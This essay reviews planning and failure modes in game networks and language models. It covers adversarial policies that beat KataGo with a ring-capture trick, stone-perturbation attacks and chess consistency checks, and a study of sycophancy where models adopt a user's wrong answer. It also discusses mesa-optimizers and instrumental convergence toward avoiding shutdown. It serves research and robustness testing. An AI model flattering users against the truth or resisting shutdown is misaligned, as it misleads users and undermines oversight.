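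In many forgotten puzzles, look-ahead provides evidence for the winning move, and the late layers weigh it against learned preferences that usually favor cautious moves, so the last layer isn't simply discarding a finished solution. Given the steering results, safety is probably one of these preferences, but the researchers haven't identified how the network implements it. The causal tests covered only one network, and the Stockfish terms measure each move's immediate effect, so other learned preferences could be involved.

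## Whether explicit search removes the blunders

Adding more planning through a programmed tree search fixes some of the networks' failures but not all. The search follows the exact rules of the game and can run for as long as the hardware allows. On forgotten puzzles, the Leela engine recovers nearly all the dropped wins with 800 nodes. But Go programs that search thousands of times more positions than that still lose to opponents that a human beginner can beat.

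### One step of tree search

Monte Carlo tree search always follows the move with the highest score. That score is the move's average result so far plus a bonus that depends on its prior, the probability the policy head gives it.

Take a position with two legal moves, results from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), and c = 1. Move A has a prior of 90 percent and an average result of 0.2. Move B wins, but its prior is 10 percent and the search has not tried it yet. An untried move has no average, so the engine has to assume one, here 0. After 16 visits to A, the scores are

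A: 0.2 + 0.9 · √16 / 17 = 0.41

B: 0 + 0.1 · √16 / 1 = 0.40.

After the search follows A once more, A's score falls just below B's, and the search tries B. If the network evaluates the resulting position at 0.8, B's score rises to 1.01 and most of the following visits go there. If the network wrongly evaluates it at −0.6, B's score drops to −0.39, and the search does not return to B until it has made about 290 visits in total.

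A lower prior delays the first look at B:

| Prior of the winning move | Visits to A before the search tries B |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17 |
| 1% | 581 |
| 0.1% | about 42,000 |

So the search can miss a win because it stops too early, because the network wrongly evaluates the positions at the ends of its lines (the leaves), or because the prior directs it to other moves. Unlimited visits would remove all three problems. In practice visits are limited, so whether the search finds the win depends on how many visits the position needs.

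### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling all its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with tree search and learns from games against itself, much as Leela does.

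Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

An early version of the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. A new adversary, trained against KataGo with that rule in place, learned to exploit a more serious weakness. It places a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but usually fails to do this in time.

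| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo already plays better than any human with far fewer than 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Search clearly helps, but the last two rows have only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Some of the improvement may also come from the adversary, which predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.

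The adversary is otherwise a weak player. It ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, a novice himself, beat it. Another, an expert player, learned the strategy from its games and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

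### Why rings cause trouble

KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a post quoted in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He believes the network estimates a group's safety by, in effect, tracing the group in every direction and adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Wu estimates that this method works on more than 99.9 percent of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. The maze network DT-Net failed on loops for a similar reason.

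Wu's account suggests that convolution might cause the blunders, since it passes information from neighbor to neighbor. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a Go program with a transformer instead. It reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to defend a ring of stones.

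### How the defenses fared

The transformer was one of three defenses that Tseng and colleagues examined. Another came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 have started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings. For the third, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it.

KataGo's defense worked against the original adversary, which stopped winning. But the researchers could then train new adversaries against the defended networks:

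| Network attacked | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, relative to the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |

All the adversaries in the table still attack rings, but the rings differ in size and shape. A person would find the variants about equally easy to defend against, so the networks seem to have learned particular rings rather than what rings have in common. Each network faced a different adversary, so the rows don't show that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024.

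One new adversary used another trick, leading KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from recapturing. The adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids.

KataGo has improved since these tests. According to its training site, a new and very strong network joined the project in April 2026. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions continuing work on blind spots through 2025, but it also describes Go networks in general as weaker in positions with very large groups or capturing races, and a ring attack involves both.

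In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). The match mainly shows how big a head start the best human needs, and it provides little evidence about blunders. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game Shin protected his lead by settling a large part of the board early.

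### Adding stones that don't matter

The ring attack takes a whole game to set up. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for single positions in which a Go program blunders. They took boards from recorded games and added one stone, or one of each color, where it made no difference to the result. They used KataGo with 800 simulations (visits) as the examiner and counted an altered board only if KataGo's estimate of the winning chances stayed within 10 percentage points of the estimate for the original board. The attack succeeded if the program under test chose a move that lowered those chances by at least 50 points.

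The researchers tested KataGo at several search budgets on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had played against itself:

| Simulations per move | Games with a blunder, one added stone | Two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

These are shares of games in which the researchers found at least one such board, and each game had hundreds of thousands of possible boards. With 50 simulations and two stones, they tested about 90,000 boards per game and found one that worked in 13 of the 19 games, or roughly one per 130,000 boards tested.

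Search also made the mistakes subtler. Amateur players could confirm every sampled blunder by networks without search, but only 70 percent of those by programs with search.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues found that the network relies too heavily on the last move. When they averaged its policy with the one it gives for a reordered list of moves, the attack's success rate with one added stone and no search fell from 84 to 58 percent.

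### Chess evaluations that contradict each other

It is hard to prove a strong chess engine wrong, because few people or programs can judge its decisions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoided this problem by comparing evaluations that ought to agree. For example, the evaluation shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move, when the two sides swap positions, or when a board with no pawns and no castling is rotated. It should also stay about the same after the engine's recommended move.

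They ran the Leela engine with 400 nodes and measured how far apart the two evaluations were, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win:

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
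| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A large gap between the evaluations proves that at least one is badly wrong, though the engine might still choose the right move. In one position from a master game, the engine wrongly recommended a rook move for Black. It put Black's winning chances at 68 percent before the move and 0 percent after it.

Searching eight times as many nodes reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic scales, and if that trend continued, reducing failures by a factor of 100 would take about 160 to 6,000 times as many nodes. An evolutionary algorithm that looked for positions where the engine contradicted itself found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

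### Too little search, wrong evaluations or a misleading prior

The best evidence that some searches stop too early comes from positions where KataGo missed its last chance to beat the ring attack. Wang and colleagues took ten such positions from games KataGo had played with 1,600 visits per move and had it search them again. It found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

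Those games came from an earlier adversary. The final adversary had trained against deeper search and set longer traps. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 against the earlier adversary. In five positions that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still played a losing move every time with a billion.

A Go position in the middle of a game offers about 150 legal moves, which makes more than 10¹⁷ (150⁸) possible eight-move lines. No search can examine them all, so the network has to pick out the lines that matter. In one position where the capture was only three moves away, KataGo still chose the wrong move with a million visits and found the right one with 2.5 million. There are only about 3.4 million (150³) three-move lines in total, so the network's guidance had saved the search very little work.

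The ring attack seems to work mainly because KataGo misjudges the positions at the leaves of its search. Even with 4,096 visits, KataGo typically put its winning chances above 99 percent for most of a game it was losing, often until one move before the capture. Search corrects such an error only when its lines come close to the capture. Trying the right move sooner wouldn't help much, because KataGo also evaluates the wrong moves as winning. In forgotten chess puzzles, by contrast, the value head usually rates the position as winning once the correct move is on the board, so a short search is enough.

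The added stones provide the clearest evidence for a misleading prior. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, KataGo can capture a large white group but still hasn't found that the capture is good after 50 simulations, because it gave the move too low a prior. An attack on the choice of move counted as successful only if the examiner still rated the original move as good on the altered board. The network could therefore recognize a good move that the shorter search neglected. The examiner had 16 times as many simulations, though, so too little search is also part of the explanation.

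Separate attacks on KataGo's evaluation succeeded in 58 percent of games at 50 simulations, so the added stones affect the evaluation as well as the prior. A misleading prior can't explain every inconsistency in chess either. Fluri and colleagues also found failures on all their checks in Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search with no policy head. The failures occurred with both its neural network and its older, handwritten evaluation.

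### How much rare failures matter

These failures arguably affect only a tiny fraction of positions. KataGo and Leela win almost every ordinary game against people, and the researchers deliberately searched for positions where the programs fail. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before they did.

For ordinary use, this is a good argument. Suppose an engine chooses 40 moves in a game, each with an independent 0.03 percent chance of the severe inconsistency that Fluri and colleagues found after recommended moves. About 1.2 percent of games would then contain such an inconsistency, and many of those inconsistencies wouldn't change the result.

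The argument fails when the opponent can choose the positions. Rings that threaten a large group are rare in natural games, but the adversary repeatedly produces them from an empty board using only legal moves. We therefore can't use a failure rate measured on ordinary games to predict the result against someone who knows the weakness. The added stones are less worrying in this respect because Lan and colleagues have no systematic way of steering a real game towards their boards.

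### Which situations "robust" should cover

In Go, as in chess, a robust player has to withstand its opponent's moves, so any definition of robustness must specify which opponents count. Including every possible opponent would set an impossible standard, since no program plays a game as complex as Go perfectly.

Tseng and colleagues propose three narrower standards. Under the first, a program is robust if an ordinarily skilled person could not reliably do much better by taking over at certain moments, even if an all-knowing observer chose the moments. KataGo fails this standard because an amateur can see that the ring is in danger and capture the stones inside it.

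The second standard measures how much computing power it takes to train an opponent that beats the program. An opponent that wins half its games can't require more computing power than the program's own training used, because an equal copy would win half. The adversaries in the defense table used between 9 and 26 percent of that amount.

The third standard measures how quickly a program's results improve when it searches more. A program can do well by this standard and badly by the first. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost 81 percent of its games to one new adversary at 512 visits but 4 percent at 4,096 visits. Another adversary still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits.

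If a program plays against people who want to beat it, the test set should include every position an opponent can reach by legal play, with extra weight on those that are easy to find. If it only analyzes ordinary games, a sample of those games is enough, and KataGo is extremely reliable on them. No single rating can describe both cases. Ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a stronger opponent will usually beat a weaker one, but KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary.

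## Internal plans and wrong answers in language models

A language model makes one pass through its layers for every token it writes, much as the Leela network makes one pass for every move. But it can use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, so a plan it forms can influence a word it writes much later. Researchers often test this with rhymes, because the rhyming word comes at the end of a line and the words before it have to lead up to it.

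### A rhyme planned at the line break

Researchers at Anthropic first demonstrated such a plan in 2025, in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the Plan?*, 2026).

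When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. They could even make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. This was good evidence that the model used the plan, but it came from a few examples in a model that outsiders can't inspect. Later studies used models with published weights.

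### Planning for a word and preparing for it

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require two things of a plan. It must cause the model to write a particular word later, which they call forward planning, and it must shape the words in between to fit that word, which they call backward planning. For example, a model might represent "Austin" while processing "The capital of Texas", but this wouldn't count as backward planning because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

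Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences in which a small word depends on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" if its next word will be "accountant". The largest model correctly chose "an" more than 80 percent of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In another task, the models had to say how many dogs remained. Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but chose the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

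This is probably the closest parallel to a forgotten chess puzzle, because the model can compute an exact answer but doesn't use it when it matters. Editing the plan also changed the output in the "a" or "an" task. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the planned word by five, models that had wrongly chosen "a" became much more likely to write "an". Setting those features to zero made models that had correctly chosen "an" less likely to write it. But when the mid-sized models failed, far fewer of these features were active than when they succeeded. Their plans were already weak, whereas the chess network shows clear signs of look-ahead on most forgotten puzzles.

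The results for couplets were more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 first lines, and even the best model rhymed only about 60 percent of the time. When a model rhymed, they edited the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and had it write the second line again. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines written with and without the edit, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the edit had not made the line lead up to that rhyme any better. Near the end of the second line, the models' attention goes back to the end of the first and retrieves the sound to match, which may explain this result. This is closer to looking up a rhyme at the last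 moment than to building a line around it, although the larger models sometimes prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

### Evidence from smaller models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the difference between a model's average activations for lines with one rhyme and for lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In one example, this edit changed Gemma 2 9B's output from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

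Maar and colleagues tested backward planning on unedited couplets by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. They conclude that all language models with at least 1 billion parameters plan in this way.

The two studies' conclusions differ partly because their thresholds differ. A slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme would beat chance in Maar and colleagues' test but might not make one line noticeably better than another in Hanna and Ameisen's.

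In most of these models, steering worked best on the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Steering there is a little like changing the prompt. It would also affect a model that looked up the rhyme only at the last moment, so the changed ending alone doesn't show that the model had planned ahead.

### Rhymes that probes can decode but most models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026) addressed this problem in *Where's the Plan?* by testing the last word and the line break separately in 14 models. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better with activations from the line break than with those from the next token. On ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

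They then replaced the activations at one of the two locations, in every layer, with those from a first line that had a different rhyme. In one case, a model given a line ending in "doom" received activations from a line ending in "dread", and its second line ended in "bed". The table gives the share of attempts in which the rhyme changed to the new one:

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
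|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the rhyme stored at the line break. In the other 13 models, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7 percent of the time. Ma and Rui traced the difference largely to five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma, that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only that path changed the rhyme in 57 percent of attempts, compared with 63 percent for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer.

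In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, the future rhyme was decodable at the line break, but editing it there hardly affected the output. The next-box probe in the Sokoban network gave a similar result. In both cases, the edit may have failed because the network had access to a second copy of the information. Here, the original rhyme word was still in the prompt, and the model could attend to it. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 attempts per pair. That is enough to show a large difference between Gemma-3 27B and the other models, but the exact rates are uncertain. Ma and Rui don't know what makes Gemma-3 27B different.

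### Early commitment in two small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) argues that small transformers commit to an answer early and that no later layer corrects it. Jacopin calls this prolepsis and studied it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In the main example, Gemma completes a verse whose last word should rhyme with "about". Suppressing features for that sound and adding one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46 percent.

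The edit worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. The paper originally presented this as a replication of the Anthropic result, but a revision in July 2026 reports that the same edit at the line break has no effect in these models. The edit therefore doesn't reveal a plan by Hanna and Ameisen's definition, because it affects only the next word.

Replacing the rhyme also rarely worked as well in Jacopin's tests as in the Anthropic study, where Claude ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of 25 poems. Jacopin tried 136 combinations of a prompt and a replacement rhyme, and the added word reached a probability of 10 percent in only nine.

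Jacopin tested whether later layers could reverse the commitment by adding "around" from layer 22 of Gemma's 26 and then "back" in the last three, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, to 51 percent, and that of "back" stayed close to zero. This shows only that one artificial edit failed to undo another, not that the network can't correct its own choices. A useful control would be to add "back" alone in those layers to check that it can change the output at all.

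Jacopin found a similar pattern when Llama recalled facts. Replacing the activations for a question's subject in the first four layers changed the answer in 22.5 percent of cases, but replacing them in the last four never did. Jacopin concludes that the answer is fixed by layer 12. However, the network may have already copied what it needs to a later token by then, so editing the subject would have no effect even if the answer could still change.

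Llama's rhymes look more like the forgotten puzzles. The logit lens showed rhyming words at layers 11 to 14 but not at the last layer, and the model rhymes unreliably. Jacopin suggests that Llama's 16 layers may be enough to find a rhyme but too few to retain it. This is still a hypothesis, because Gemma and Llama differ in much more than depth.

### Correct answers that fade in late layers

Sandmann and colleagues compare the overrides in the Leela network with two studies of language models. The earlier one is Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with systematically wrong labels, such as calling every positive review negative and every negative one positive. They then used the logit lens to compare the accuracy of intermediate layers with that of the output. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters,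 the averages over 14 datasets were:

| Parts of GPT-J used | Accuracy after correct examples | Accuracy after wrong examples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Without any layers after 16 | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Without attention after layer 16 | 64.5% | 47.6% |
| Without feed-forward steps after layer 16 | 65.8% | 38.0% |

After wrong examples, the model was about 10 points more accurate at layer 16 than at the output. The wrong labels had already lowered accuracy by layer 16, where the gap between the two columns was 16 points, and the gap grew to 28 by the end. These averages don't show how often the model ranked the correct answer first and then dropped it.

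Most of the damage in the late layers came from attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads reduced the gap by 38.9 percent on average. Most of the override in the Leela network happens in a step that can't bring in new information, but GPT-J's late layers bring in new evidence from the prompt. Acting on that evidence isn't obviously a mistake, because someone who consistently swaps two labels might want the model to swap them too.

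In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, each preceded by a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong. The models chose it 63.7 percent of the time on average, though this includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. The rate was almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert.

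In Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the correct answer pulling ahead at around layers 16 to 19 when the user gave no opinion. When the user gave one, the wrong answer pulled ahead, and the correct answer never had a strong lead. Despite the paper's title, the opinion seems to prevent the correct answer from emerging rather than replace an answer the network had already found.

Wang and colleagues also took Llama's layer 32 activations from prompts without a user's opinion and inserted them when the prompt included one. This reduced sycophancy by 36 percent, and the reverse swap induced it. But the model has only 32 layers, so this comes close to swapping the final answers and gives little evidence of where the error begins.

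### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A simulator can check whether a Sokoban plan solves the level, and a chess engine can usually confirm that a move wins. A couplet has many acceptable endings, so a language model that replaces one planned rhyme with another may do no worse. A single push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, but a language model can often recover from a poor word choice. For example, after writing "a" when "accountant" needed "an", it can still finish with "bookkeeper".

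Multiple-choice questions do have correct answers, but choosing a letter doesn't require planning a sequence of actions, so the studies of false examples and sycophancy don't examine planning. The rhyme studies do, but their plans have no single best answer. Hanna and Ameisen's sentence about the dogs has a correct answer and requires planning, but only one word ahead.

It is also harder to decide which outcome a language model should reach. The Leela network's choice in a forgotten puzzle is nearly always an error, even by the standard of its training. But a model trained to continue text might be right, by the standard of its own training, to continue a pattern of wrong labels, even though its answer is a wrong classification.

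Language models can also reason in writing, which gives them more computation before they answer, as thinking steps do for the Sokoban network. A model that makes a mistake in a single pass may correct it as it writes. Developers train this ability by having the model write several solutions to a problem and reinforcing those that reach the correct answer. Sandmann and colleagues argue that this training would rarely correct a preference like the one in Leela, because the model can't learn from solutions it never writes. They leave open whether such overrides occur in mathematical reasoning.

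How much this matters depends on the number of steps affected. The Leela network still gives the correct move in a forgotten puzzle an average probability of 16.9 percent. If a written solution depended on one choice with that probability, 16 attempts would include the correct choice at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.169)¹⁶ ≈ 95 percent

of cases, and training could reinforce it. If the solution needed five such choices in a row, the figure would fall to about 0.2 percent.

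## Whether these networks pursue goals of their own

When a network misses a win, it may have tried to win and failed, or it may have been pursuing a different goal. The second explanation makes sense only if the network has a goal. The researchers who analyzed the Sokoban network's internals think it has one, while Jenner doubts that the chess network represents a goal anywhere.

### The claim about the Sokoban network

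Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) present the DRC as proof that "agentic" mesa-optimizers exist, citing its planning process and what they call its learned value function. The word "agentic" distinguishes the DRC from an earlier candidate. Oswald and colleagues had argued that transformers internally optimize the regression error by fitting a linear regression to the examples in their input. That optimization produces a prediction rather than a course of action.

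In July 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues called the DRC a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, before they had evidence that it searches. The full paper on the same network reported, with low confidence, that it does not search, and by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, a mesa-optimizer must search. Later work on the network's weights supplied some of the missing evidence.

Taufeeque and colleagues have since made some of their wording more cautious. The original title of their 2025 paper included "a transition model and value function", but they dropped both terms from the title when they published it at the ICLR conference in 2026. In the slides for their talk there, they still call the DRC a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but describe only "sort of" a value function.

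In the slides, Taufeeque and colleagues also define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. They equate optimization with search, in which an algorithm considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to represent its objective explicitly, which is the hardest requirement for the DRC to meet.

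### Route strength as a value function

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates future reward, with later rewards discounted. The DRC was built with one, an output called the critic. Training uses the critic to judge whether actions turned out better or worse than expected, but the network doesn't use the critic's estimate to choose its moves.

The value function that Taufeeque and colleagues say they discovered is the strength of the activations in the path channels. Obstacles lower this strength, the extension kernels spread the change along the route, and the stronger of two competing directions suppresses the weaker. Other channels can influence the choice by strengthening or weakening a route.

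A conventional planner gives each plan a single number for how good it is, but the DRC has no such number. Each square on a route has its own activation, and the activations of neighboring squares adjust each other until they settle. Each of the three layers also has its own version of the plan, with its own activation strengths.

Route strength also differs from the training reward because it has no term for the length of the route, while the reward penalizes every step. The DRC usually takes short routes anyway, because routes grow one square at a time and it usually chooses the first to connect. The critic probably does measure length, by counting the active squares, but its output plays no part in choosing the plan.

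In the experiment with two half-finished routes, each two squares short of the target, the network kept the one of 13 squares instead of the one of 7. If we assume that this box is the only one, and ignore any walking between pushes, the discounted reward for a route of *n* pushes is

11 · 0.97ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 · (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / 0.03.

This gives 8.5 points for 7 pushes and 6.5 for 13. An accurate value function would score the shorter route almost 2 points higher, but route strength was greater for the longer one.

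The version in which the shorter route had fewer squares left to fill is less informative, because the network should choose the shorter route whether it prefers short routes or early connection.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the departure from the reward benign. That seems right if it only makes solutions longer, since the agent loses a few points and still solves the level. But favoring the first route that connects could do more harm when that route blocks another box. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, the push that sealed the corridor also completed the shortest possible route to a target. The same rule may have contributed to that mistake, though nobody has traced it in the weights of Bush and colleagues' network.

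### How well the claim fits the definition

Search requires several candidates, and the experiment with the planted routes is good evidence that the DRC can hold more than one. Both routes reached the target before the network dropped one of them. The experimenters had drawn most of each route, but the level with two equally long routes shows that the network also produces competing candidates on its own. In both cases, the candidates are routes for a single box, not solutions to a whole level.

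Evaluation is harder to establish, because route strength both marks a move as part of the plan and determines whether the move survives. A conventional planner can store a complete plan with a low score, whereas in the DRC a plan with a low score fades. Route strength might therefore measure how firmly the network has committed to a route rather than how good the route is.

The failed value probe of 2024 is consistent with either reading. Taufeeque and colleagues used it to predict the critic's estimate from one square at a time, and it explained 41 to 79 percent of the variation, depending on the layer. Even this result may reflect information about the whole board, because the network feeds board-wide averages back to every square. A probe that used only activations averaged over the board explained at least 95 percent. So the critic's estimate seems to be a total for the board, and the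 researchers found no separate estimates for individual plans. The network doesn't seem to compare routes by predicting reward.

To test whether route strength works as a value or measures only commitment, one could train a network on levels where some targets are worth five points and others one. If it works as a value, routes to the five-point targets should be stronger even when they are no easier to complete. If it measures only commitment, it should depend on how early and how completely a route connects.

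The requirement for an explicit objective is the hardest to meet. In a program with an explicit objective, a programmer can change how much short solutions matter by editing one term. The DRC has no such term, and its preference for short routes comes from how its kernels extend routes. Changing that preference would mean changing how the kernels do this.

The channels that mark the targets are the closest thing the DRC has to an explicit representation of its goal. Routes grow backward from these marks, so the marks form a map of where the boxes should go. An experimenter could activate those channels at a floor square that isn't a target and see whether the agent pushes a box there. If it did, the goal's location would be a separate, replaceable part of the network. But this edit couldn't give the network a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes as far apart as possible.

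The same limit applies to the simpler maze network that led to the Sokoban research. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls that network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. The post adds that the network's range of goals is too narrow to be useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The DRC is a better example because it handles several boxes and irreversible moves, but its goals are also limited to connecting things to marked squares.

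The DRC is therefore a mesa-optimizer by the definition in the group's talk, and a borderline case by the original definition. It compares routes and keeps the stronger one, but much of what looks like its objective is built into how it extends those routes.

### What Jenner expects to find in the chess network

Jenner thinks it quite unlikely that the Leela network has an objective that someone could replace. In the post accompanying their paper, he explains that he and his colleagues didn't look for one. He had expected to find only search built from chess-specific rules of thumb, without a compact, explicit representation of the objective.

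The experiments don't establish how the look-ahead works. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might start from a potential checkmate and work out how to prepare for it, or it might start from the moves available now and judge each by what could follow. The first would require the network to represent a desirable result early in the computation, which would be a small step towards an explicit goal. The second could rely entirely on learned judgments about positions.

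The network estimates its chances of winning through its value head. But the value head is a separate output, like the DRC's critic, and the policy head doesn't use it when the network chooses a move on its own.

The Leela engine's tree search has an objective that can be replaced. It favors moves with a high average result, Q(a). A programmer could replace that average with the value head's estimate of the chance of a draw, and the same search would steer towards draws. It would need more visits to do so well, because the policy head would still favor winning moves. The engine is therefore an optimizer by Hubinger's definition, but not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote the search.

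### Why a replaceable objective matters

In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) gives existential risk from AI as one reason for the interest in planners. He considers planning the most likely source of such risk that doesn't involve human intervention. He attributes most of that risk to instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different long-term goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off.

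This worry applies readily to a planner with a replaceable objective, because its skill doesn't depend on what the objective is. If training leaves it with a slightly wrong objective, it will pursue that objective as competently as it would have pursued the right one. Its actions may also look correct as long as the same actions serve both objectives.

The same separation would make the problem easier to fix, because researchers who found the objective could read it and perhaps rewrite it without retraining the rest of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that, if language-model agents search internally, researchers can find, audit and correct their goals in this way. Their 2024 paper adds that, if AI systems can have welfare, knowing a system's goals might help researchers tell whether those goals are being met.

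If the Leela network's aim of winning is spread over thousands of rules about chess, it has no single objective that researchers could misread or repair. Jenner considers his group's results only mildly useful for AI safety, partly because the usual reasons for studying learned search apply to systems with a compact objective.

The DRC also lacks the long-term goals in Garriga-Alonso's argument. With the discount used in training, a reward 23 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one, and a level ends after 120 steps at most. The DRC is useful for testing methods of finding a network's goals, but it isn't an example of the danger.

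### Judging the networks by outcomes

Flint's definition depends only on the basin, the situations from which a system reaches its target, and not on any of this machinery. The DRC's basin includes almost all unfiltered Boxoban levels and about three quarters of the medium ones. Tests on networks of this design suggest that it also includes levels with a few extra boxes and levels where walls appear during play. The basin includes some interference with the network itself, since the DRC often replaced a poor plan that experimenters had imposed on it.

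The boundary between the levels the agent solves and those it fails is irregular. With six thinking steps, it solves some medium levels that it otherwise fails, but fails others that it otherwise solves. On the zig-zag levels, adding one row and one column to the board can determine whether the agent succeeds. When it fails, it often makes the level unsolvable and then moves in circles until time runs out.

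The set of positions from which the Leela network wins depends on its opponent. By the standard Elo formula, a player scores about 99 percent against someone rated 800 points lower and 9 percent against someone rated 400 points higher. The network playing alone would therefore beat most people from almost any balanced position and from many bad ones, but it would lose to the strongest engines from many of the same positions.

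A mistake in chess is also less final than one that locks a Sokoban level. After missing a mate, the network can still win if the opponent makes a mistake. Strong opponents rarely do, and the game then moves steadily towards the outcome the opponent is aiming for.

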